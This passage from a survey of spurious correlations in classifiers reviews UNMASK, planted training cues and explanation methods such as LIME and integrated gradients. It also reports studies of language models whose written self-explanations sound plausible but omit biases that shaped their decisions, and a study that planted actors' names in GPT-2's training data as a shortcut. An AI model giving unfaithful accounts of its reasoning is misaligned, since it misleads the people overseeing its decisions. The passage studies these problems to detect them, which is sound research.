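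The program then ran every rule on every example and tested the associations on 70% of the data. It used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a two-by-two table at least as lopsided as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, about 26 of the 516 tests would pass at the 5% level by luck. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the accepted associations should be false.

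A pattern also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and it had to pass again on the remaining 30% of the examples. This second check removes patterns that arose by chance, but not quirks found throughout the collection. The ten patterns with the best combined scores for strength, frequency and precision went on to the next stage.

Ravuru and Srivastava use the word "never" to introduce the problem, and say it has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. In their detailed results, that figure is for a rule that is true when the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never".

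For the conflict-case check, the program took examples that contained a pattern but did not have the label usually associated with it. It compared how often the classifier predicted that label for these examples and for examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa.

GPT-4o then edited examples to remove the patterns while keeping the label. The program checked that the rule no longer held, and Qwen3-32B labelled the edited pair without being told the intended answer. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. The researchers counted a pattern as used only if removing it lowered the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop was significant in a paired t-test.

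### Correlation in the data and use by the classifier

These edits produced the result given earlier, that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap affected BERT most, lowering the probability of entailment by up to 15 points, while removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. Every pattern had passed the conflict-case check, so only the edits revealed the difference between the two classifiers.

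One pattern combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio for contradiction is 5.39, almost twice that of the negation words, but removing it from 78 examples had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91). Even a strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a classifier uses the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, which pairs words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis. The edits did not confirm this pattern for either classifier. But this is weaker evidence, because only 27 examples were available and BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as for negation words. The researchers estimate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

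They also applied UNMASK to BERT classifiers trained on two collections of film reviews. The program found patterns such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 patterns occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average change in probability was less than one point. The researchers consider this the correct result, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

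The result shows only that BERT's prediction does not depend on particular words like "excellent". BERT may still use these words when they are present. An edited review has to remain favourable, so it must still contain other praise, which may be enough to sustain the prediction without them.

The procedure can also confirm legitimate signals. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to toxic comments, the confirmed pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often what makes a comment toxic. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points.

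Passing all four steps therefore shows that a classifier uses a feature, but not that the feature is spurious. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) points out that standard statistical methods do not distinguish spurious associations from others. Someone who knows the task has to decide whether the association will hold where the classifier will be used. This decision matters for UNMASK because its last stage retrains the classifier to depend less on the confirmed patterns.

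People also choose the thresholds and limit what the search can find. UNMASK misses spurious patterns in topic or writing style because rules about these are harder to write as code than rules about length or particular words.

### How edits go wrong

An edit may change a sentence's meaning. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label. In some of the failures, GPT-4o had softened a claim, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If the edited sentence no longer contradicts the premise, the classifier should assign a lower probability of contradiction, so the drop isn't evidence that it relied on the word "never".

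An edit can also leave part of the cue in place. In an example that Ravuru and Srivastava present as a success, the original hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The rule no longer detects a negation, since "cannot" is not among its 21 words, but a classifier that responds to negation in general could still respond to "cannot". Such edits would make the classifier's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

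A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this with a reward model that scored film reviews. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. In one example the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors, so the rise doesn't show that the reward model penalises opening vowels.

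They correct for this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original feature, then comparing the two rewrites. In the example, the review with its opening vowel restored also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect vanished. Across the experiment, this method correctly estimated an effect near zero, while using a single rewrite gave a false effect that grew with the number of typing errors. The method works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions, which is plausible for typing errors but may not be for, say, length.

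UNMASK can overstate a pattern's effect when several patterns occur together, because by default it removes all the patterns it detects in a text at once. If a comment contains both a religious term and an insult, the edit may delete both, and the program counts the whole drop toward each. The 43-point drop it reports for religious terms is therefore an upper limit. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, they still confirmed nine of the ten toxicity patterns for BERT, all except exclamations.

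Edited text may also be unlike anything in the training data. Matton and colleagues note that one version of a text may need only a small substitution while another needs a longer or less fluent rewrite. Even a one-word change can produce an odd text. In the hospital experiment described earlier, Sakib and colleagues changed the patient's gender in the prompt but left the discharge summary unchanged. If the summary also mentions the patient's gender, one of the two versions contradicts itself, and some of the changed answers could be due to that contradiction.

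### Planting a cue on purpose

All these methods try to discover what an existing classifier uses, so some doubt always remains. Researchers can avoid most of this doubt by planting a cue in the training data, training a classifier, and confirming that it has learned the cue.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copied some texts from collections of film reviews and Wikipedia comments, inserted made-up symbols into the copies, and labelled them according to the symbols, regardless of what the text said. Adding these copies made each collection 20% larger. In the simplest version, one symbol determined the label, while in another the label depended on the order of two symbols.

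They then tested the classifiers on new texts in which only the symbols predicted the label. Classifiers trained with the planted cue were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, as guessing would. Together, these results leave little doubt that the classifiers trained with the cue used the symbols. On ordinary test texts, the planted cue lowered accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on average, so held-out accuracy would not have been useful for detecting the problem.

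Researchers who study whether people can detect spurious patterns need to know which words a classifier relies on and whether those words are valid cues. Without this knowledge, they can't tell whether a participant is right to say that a hotel review classifier wrongly relies on "floor". They also need to include a classifier without spurious patterns, because otherwise a participant who suspects every classifier would get a perfect score.

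In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set numerical limits for calling an image classifier spurious or normal. To test the classifiers they later showed to human reviewers, they took images that lacked the planted mark and had not received the label associated with it, added the mark, and measured the share that then received that label. They called a classifier spurious if the share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every mark they tested.

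A planted cue should also resemble one that could arise naturally. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier data set in which researchers inserted the word "text" into favourable sentences and "video" into unfavourable ones. The results were ungrammatical, so readers could spot the cue without help. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues instead deleted every unfavourable sentence containing "movie" from a collection of film reviews, which left only genuine sentences but meant that "movie" occurred only in favourable ones. A BERT classifier trained on this collection correctly classified only 47.5% of the test sentences that contained the word.

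Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained "movie". Someone who read 20 random sentences would have about an even chance of never seeing the word. Idahl and colleagues therefore warn that studies that show participants only examples with the planted cue may overstate how useful explanations are in practice.

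## What explanations show a reader and what they leave out

People can test a word they already suspect by editing texts, but if they don't suspect any, they need a hint. Software usually provides one by highlighting the words that mattered most to a prediction. The highlights come from a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each word's contribution. Different methods of computing these scores often pick out different words.

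### From word weights to coloured words

A linear classifier has a weight for every word, and these weights serve as importance scores. Lai and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each hotel review with the largest weights, positive or negative. Signed highlights use colour to show which label a word counts towards, while unsigned highlights show only how important the word is.

One fake review begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" and goes on to praise the room. The classifier correctly called it deceptive. Its last two sentences look like this in the two displays:

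| Display | End of the review |
|---|---|
| Signed | Thank you so much, **I will be back** (red)! **Very** (green) tidy room as well! |
| Unsigned | Thank you so much, **I will be back** (blue)! **Very** (blue) tidy room as well! |

Red words count towards "deceptive" and green words towards "genuine", and a darker shade means a larger weight. In the whole review, the red words are "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and the green words are "on", "that" and "very". A reader who sees all these words in blue cannot tell that "very" counted against the predicted label, and might easily read it as gushing and therefore as another sign of a fake.

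In a linear classifier, a word has the same weight in every text, so "very" is green wherever it is highlighted. Classifiers like BERT don't have such weights, so the scores have to be computed by observing how the predictions change or by examining the internal calculations.

### How LIME scores the words in one text

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It submits altered texts and records the predictions, in five steps:

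1. Delete words at random from the text, many times over, to make shortened versions.
2. Get the classifier's probability for the label on each version.
3. Give each version a closeness weight, which is larger the more of the original text it keeps.
4. Select a small number of words, such as ten, that best account for the probabilities.
5. Fit a linear formula to those words and use its coefficients as their scores.

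The last step chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a shortened version, f(z) is the classifier's probability, g(z) is the formula's estimate and π(z) is the closeness weight. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 versions of each text in their experiments.

The invented review "Luxury bathroom, Chicago" has only three words, so we can list every version that keeps at least one of them. In this example, a version missing one word has a closeness weight of 0.75, and a version missing two has a weight of 0.25.

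| Words kept | Closeness weight | Classifier's probability of "deceptive" | Estimate from LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| luxury, bathroom, Chicago | 1 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| luxury, Chicago | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.880 |
| bathroom, Chicago | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.535 |
| luxury, bathroom | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.305 |
| Chicago | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.715 |
| luxury | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.485 |
| bathroom | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.140 |

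The best-fitting formula starts at 0.320, adds 0.395 if "Chicago" is present, adds 0.165 if "luxury" is present, and subtracts 0.180 if "bathroom" is present. A signed display would therefore show "Chicago" in dark red, "luxury" in a lighter red and "bathroom" in green.

The formula fits well here because the invented classifier is nearly linear for small changes to this text. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a classifier is very non-linear even for small changes to a text, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully.

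LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance, because it can test only a tiny fraction of the possible deletions in a long text. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup messages. Different runs could select different words for some messages about atheism or Christianity, but every run selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one message in a test of distinguishing electronics from cryptography.

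Zhang and colleagues thought these three words were relevant and made the classifier seem very credible. But "Sternlight" appears to be the surname of a frequent poster in the cryptography group, and Netcom was an internet provider. If so, LIME had exposed a spurious pattern like the posters' names in the atheism messages, and the researchers took it as a reason to trust the classifier.

### Gradients, attention and training examples

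Other methods look inside the classifier. A gradient measures how much the output would change if someone slightly altered the numbers that represent a word. It can be close to zero even for an important word if the classifier is already almost certain of the label. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by starting from a blank input, such as all zeros, and moving towards the real text in m small steps. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the word's numbers:

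scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

Here x is the text, b is the blank input, ∇ᵢ is the gradient for word i, and k runs from 1 to m. The scores can be positive or negative, so the highlights can be signed.

Attention weights are the proportions in which BERT mixes information from other words into its representation of each word. They lie between 0 and 1, so they can produce only unsigned highlights. Researchers dispute whether they explain predictions at all. As Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) recount in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Jain and Wallace examined how well attention matched gradient-based scores and concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation.

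Another approach shows training texts instead of words. Software estimates how a prediction would change if a particular text had been missing from the training data, then displays the most influential texts. This may help with cues such as word overlap, because a series of training pairs with the same overlap could make the pattern visible, but the reader still has to notice what the pairs have in common. Bastings and colleagues also note that highlights may not be enough to find patterns beyond individual words.

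### Choosing which texts to show

An explanation of one text can show only the cues in that text, and readers don't have time to go through thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed SP-LIME, which chooses a few texts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible.

The rule starts with a table W that has a row for each text and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's score in text i, ignoring its sign, and is zero if the explanation doesn't include the word. The overall importance of word j is

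Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and the coverage of a set of texts V is

c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over the words that appear in at least one explanation in V.

SP-LIME looks for the set of at most B texts with the greatest coverage, where B is the number of texts the reader is willing to examine. Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, so the program adds one text at a time, always taking the one that increases coverage most. This method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

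In this invented example, four newsgroup messages have explanations drawn from five words, and all the scores are 1 or 0.

| | posting | host | god | church | faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Message 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Message 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of two messages, SP-LIME first picks Message 2, which scores 4.56. Messages 1 and 3 each score 3.15 on their own, but they now add nothing because Message 2 already covers all their words. SP-LIME picks Message 4 second because both of its words are new, although it scores only 2 on its own.

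Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rule with simulated users. They added ten meaningless features to some product reviews. Each feature was twice as common with one label as with the other in the training data, but equally common with both in the final test. They then trained pairs of classifiers that looked equally accurate on held-out texts but differed in accuracy by at least five percentage points in the final test. The simulated user was a program that received explanations for some texts, marked every meaningless feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the classifier that depended less on those features. It chose correctly more often with texts picked by SP-LIME than with random ones, especially when it received only a few. A human reader would not know in advance which features were meaningless.

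SP-LIME's or selection also does not depend on whether a prediction is correct, so it might display "posting" only in messages where the word points to the right label. Showing a word twice adds nothing to the score SP-LIME uses to choose examples, which is why Lai and colleagues changed the rule for their tutorials so that important words would recur.

### Whether the methods find a planted cue

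Highlights can look sensible and still misrepresent what the classifier relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that relied on at most ten known words in any text. On average, LIME found over 90% of those words.

Bastings and colleagues set a harder test with the made-up symbols they had planted in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They ranked the words in each test text by score and measured what share of the planted symbols came at the top. The table gives the range for BERT across three collections. In the middle column, a symbol determined the label only when a second symbol was also present.

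| Method | One symbol | Symbol that needs a second one | Two symbols whose order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| LIME with 3,000 versions | 98–100% | 59–88% | 71–78% |
| Integrated gradients, best overall setting | 69–99% | 50–62% | 47–71% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's numbers | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% |

The size of the gradient did best, although some researchers had dismissed it as too simple. But its scores are never negative, so they cannot show which label a word supports. LIME found single symbols reliably but often missed part of a pair.

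These rankings do not hold for other classifiers. In an LSTM, an older type of neural network, the size of the gradient put the single symbol first in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments, while the method in the last row of the table found it every time. Results also depend on a method's settings. For BERT on the same comments, LIME found the single symbol 67% of the time with 100 shortened versions and 98% with 1,000.

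A made-up symbol that fully determines the label is an unusually strong cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted real actors' names in about 0.3% of the film reviews used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One name appeared only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones. Inserting the second name into favourable test reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%.

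They then compared the score of this planted name with the score of a random name in the same 1,000 favourable reviews. LIME distinguished the two better than integrated gradients did. A new method, which traces the prediction back through the parts of the model that handle attention, did about as well as LIME and produced a wider gap between the two sets of scores.

Both experiments therefore favour LIME over integrated gradients for language models of this type. But Eshuijs and colleagues knew which name to check, whereas a reader who sees ten highlighted words in a review has to work out which, if any, is the problem.

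### Different methods highlight different words

In one example, Bastings and colleagues used four methods to explain BERT's prediction for a sentence about a film. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier relied on actors' names could find support for either answer.

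Lai, Cai and Tan compared the top ten words that different explanation methods gave for a restaurant review. For BERT, the lists from attention and LIME shared only the word "enough", and the attention list included a full stop. Even for a linear classifier, whose weights can be checked, LIME's list contained only five of the ten words with the largest weights.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured disagreement on a larger scale. They applied six explanation methods to a classifier that sorts news texts by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position on both lists. This is a strict measure, because two lists can contain the same words in a slightly different order and score zero. Ignoring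 order, two closely related gradient methods shared 61% of their top words.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into disagreements between explanations. In a follow-up study, data scientists compared conflicting explanations of predictions about criminal reoffending. In 86% of their responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

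Explanation methods that agree with each other can still be wrong, because methods that work in similar ways can share the same errors. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), LIME agreed most with SHAP, a related method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes an earlier finding that both LIME and SHAP tend to give the top rank to a word that contributed nothing.

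LIME and SHAP also matched human annotators' choices of important words better than gradient methods did, but that is a poor reason to prefer them for finding spurious patterns. No annotator would mark "posting" as evidence of atheism, so a method that correctly showed a classifier relying on that word would score lower for agreement with annotators.

### How readers misread highlights

An accurate score can still give a reader the wrong impression. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences. Every word had a red background of random intensity, supposedly showing its importance to a sentiment classifier. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

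Colour intensity had by far the greatest effect on the ratings, as it should. But with colour held constant, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower for words in long sentences and higher for strongly positive or negative words. They also rose gradually during the experiment.

Some participants mixed the model's supposed reasons with their own. One gave a red full stop a rating of 3 because it was unclear to them why a full stop would be important. This habit could make spurious patterns harder to notice, because readers are likely to discount the cues that make least sense. A header word like "Re" would also be harder to notice because it is short.

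Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again in a German fact-checking task. They also found it in a third study, which replaced the random colours with integrated gradients but did not reproduce the effect of emotional words. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the effect of word length with SHAP scores on Wikipedia texts. Replacing the coloured backgrounds with bar charts removed that effect.

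In these studies, people misjudged what the highlights showed. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined what happens when the highlights themselves are wrong. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked which of two labels an AI system would assign, a task known as simulation. The imaginary system always gave one label if the curve had a peak at a certain place and the other if it had a valley there. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped that place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then judged 20 more without it.

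| Overlap with the correct region | Correct guesses about the system's label |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants with the two least accurate kinds of highlights scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they learned almost nothing. The difference in results between 100% and 85% accurate highlights was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and 11 of those 23 could not correctly describe the rule.

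People also judged their own understanding poorly. Of those who saw highlights with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect highlights.

Baer and colleagues chose time series so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Readers of text know what the words mean, which could help them recognise a wrong highlight or lead them to reject a correct one. The overlap percentages also cannot be compared with the success rates for planted symbols. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a roughly accurate explanation is nearly as useful as an accurate one.

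### Written explanations from language models

A language model that classifies a text can also write an explanation, so many people now see a paragraph of reasons instead of highlights. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its decision, from plausible ones, which only sound reasonable. The two are hard to tell apart when the writing is fluent.

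A counterfactual edit is one way to check whether an explanation is faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The edit inserts "secretly" before "stayed". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the edit changes the model's decision, and should not present it as a reason if the decision stays the same.

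*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for factors that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations. In a loan approval task, the researchers compared two models built on the same base, one with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Each model had three unmentioned biases, so the extra training did not reduce their number. The effects were small, however, and the models mentioned about 97% of the factors that had a statistically significant influence.

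A model can mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still be misled by it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that adding a misleading text cue could make them acknowledge the cue more often and also make more of the errors it was meant to cause. A reader who sees the cue in the explanation might wrongly assume that the model has corrected for it.

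A model's later admission of a mistake is not much better evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age from a text, then revealed the right answer and asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. In 68 of its 114 sessions it used a form of the word "stereotype", for instance when it acknowledged treating enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. Yet it also relied on such stereotypes more than any other model tested.

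Other evidence favours written explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict how another model would answer new questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. People may use explanations less well than these language models did.

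These findings are compatible because an explanation can correctly describe a model's main criteria, which is enough to improve most predictions, but still omit a spurious cue that changes only a few decisions.

Tests of individual explanations also have to allow for randomness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If the decision changes after someone inserts "secretly", the word may not have caused the change. Running both versions several times would show whether the change is consistent.

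### What a highlighted word does not tell the reader

Even when a highlight is accurate and the reader understands it correctly, three things remain unknown:

- Why the word matters. All 12 people who studied highlighted hotel reviews in Lai and colleagues' interviews were unsure of this. They made up their own reasons, which helped them remember the words but may have had nothing to do with how the pattern arose.
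- Whether the pattern will hold elsewhere. "Chicago" would be just as red in an honest review of a New York hotel. Baer and colleagues note that when a model has learned a spurious pattern, an explanation can be right about the model and wrong about the task.
- What the classifier would do without the word. In the three-word review, "luxury" had a LIME score of 0.165, and deleting it lowered the probability of "deceptive" from 0.70 to 0.54. Suppose another classifier gives a probability of 0.90 if either "luxury" or "Chicago" is present, and 0.20 if neither is. With the same closeness weights, LIME gives "luxury" almost the same score, 0.166, but deleting it changes nothing, because "Chicago" is still there. The reader can discover the difference only by deleting the word and checking the new prediction.

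## Whether people notice a spurious pattern when shown explanations

A simple way to look for faults in a classifier is to read the texts it gets wrong. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) studied how well people find such texts. They trained a classifier to sort messages from the 20 Newsgroups dataset into four topics: cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. In each task, participants had ten minutes to look through 200 messages and mark the wrong labels, of which there were about 30. None of the 48 participants was studying computer science.

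Without help, participants found 6.5 of the mistakes on average. They found 12.2 when the software flagged the messages it classified with the least certainty, and 10.3 when it flagged those least like the training messages.

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that these participants saw many of the classifier's errors but did not notice the problems with the newsgroup collection. They took this as a sign that examining raw data is not enough, and added that many researchers had published classifiers for this collection without noticing the problems either. The researchers' oversight is better evidence than the participants', because Groce and colleagues had asked their participants to find wrong labels, not to say what the classifier relied on, and the software did not show which words had influenced a prediction.

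Examining a classifier's mistakes is also a poor way to find this kind of fault. A header word nearly always predicts the right label in held-out messages, so it causes few errors there. When it does cause one, the classifier may assign the wrong label with high confidence, and software that flags uncertain predictions will miss the message. In simulations without human participants, Groce and colleagues found that ranking messages by uncertainty revealed almost none of the confident errors.

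One message in the experiment asked for information about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, a religious group, and the classifier assigned it to the computers category with high confidence. Only 9 of 24 participants found this error when the software pointed out uncertain predictions. When it pointed out messages with few informative words, 19 of 23 found the error.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

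Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious pattern that the classifier's mistakes had not revealed. They used the two classifiers described earlier, one trained on the original messages about atheism and Christianity and the other on a cleaned version. The classifier trained on the original messages scored higher on held-out messages but did worse on web pages.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw up to six messages, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side. An explanation consisted of up to six words, each coloured by the label it counted towards. Participants then chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world.

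The experiment had four conditions, with 100 participants in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. The messages were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's rule, which favours messages whose explanations cover many important words.

Participants were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with the selected messages than with random ones.

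This is good evidence that ordinary readers can recognise header words and posters' names as bad reasons for a prediction. But the task was easier than finding a fault in a single classifier, because participants knew they had to choose between two classifiers and could compare the original's reasons with the more sensible ones from the cleaned classifier. They also did not have to say what was wrong with the original.

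### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test with only one classifier, using photographs. They trained it on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier was right on eight but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same pictures with the regions that influenced each prediction marked, and answered again.

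The number of people who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent evaluators.

The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of this change could come from repetition. But the rise from 12 to 25 is probably too large for repetition alone to explain. The students already knew about spurious correlations, the questions invited them to look for one, and a fifth of the pictures were conflict cases. With these clues, 12 of them had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. The study also tested only a flawed classifier, so it could not show whether explanations would have made the students suspicious of a reliable one too.

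### Dog photographs with a planted cue

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge both sound and faulty models that identify dog breeds from photographs, and varied what the participants knew in advance. The faulty models relied on a planted cue that had always appeared with one breed in training. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with machine learning.

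The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and told only one of them about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. They saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation:

- A heatmap marked the parts of the photograph that most affected the prediction. The method, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the picture.
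- Concept scores showed how strongly the model's output for a breed responded to a named idea, such as floppy ears. The method is called TCAV. Someone first has to choose the concepts and collect pictures of each one.
- Influential training images were the ones that had most affected the model's handling of the photograph.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
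|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations tested, only concept scores led participants to conclusively reject the faulty model, and only when participants had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such explanations may be ineffective for finding a cue that nobody suspects.

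The explanations still helped somewhat. Unwarned participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. With heatmaps or concept scores, they also rated it one point below the sound model. A rating of 3 suggests doubt, which might lead a careful developer to investigate, but it would not stop a faulty model from going into use.

The warning did not help people who saw heatmaps, and a separate measurement suggests why. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the planted cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a planted tag, SmoothGrad heatmaps scored 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that did not. Someone who knew about the tag and saw it highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether the model used it.

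### A program that recognises faulty models

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain the information needed to detect a spurious pattern, although people may not be able to see it. They replaced the human reader with a trained program. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained the program to distinguish the two kinds of model using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on the other 30 of each.

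The table shows how often it was right across three planted cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise. Guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Pictures of flat shapes | Pictures of three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With three-dimensional shapes, the program was right at least 98% of the time when identifying a faulty model from heatmaps of pictures that had no planted cue and showed an unrelated shape. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing obvious in these heatmaps that would help a person.

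This does not contradict the study of dog photographs, because Cardozo and colleagues tested what a program could extract from explanations, not what people could. Their program had also learned from many models already labelled as relying on that particular cue or not, and a developer looking for an unknown cue would have no such labels. The result supports building tools that analyse explanations automatically, but it gives no reason to expect more from people who read them.

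### What image studies can show about text

Adebayo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data. A highlighted word is easier to interpret than a bright patch on a photograph. A reader who sees "posting" highlighted knows which feature to question, while someone looking at a heatmap has to work out whether the model is using a dog's ear or the grass behind it.

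However, a tag or a stripe has nothing to do with a dog's breed, whereas "chicago" and "floor" both belong in a hotel review. People who overlook an out-of-place object in a picture might find these words even harder to question. Some text cues, such as length, dialect and word overlap, also have no definite location. They are more like a blurred background, which the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not reliably reveal even when the researchers knew it was there.

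The image studies therefore do not show how often readers will notice a spurious word. They are more useful as examples of how to test this, by including a sound model and separating people who know about the cue from those who do not.

### Readers comparing weaker and stronger text classifiers

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) also asked people to choose between two classifiers, but with less obvious faults. One pair classified Amazon product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The weaker classifier was undertrained, with one pass through the data instead of eight, and had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the other.

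Another pair of classifiers sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. The weaker one was trained on abstracts from only one specialism in each subject, such as quantum physics for physics. Its F1 score was 0.85, against 0.94 for the stronger one. This flaw is closer to a spurious pattern, because the classifier may rely on the vocabulary of one specialism to identify a whole subject.

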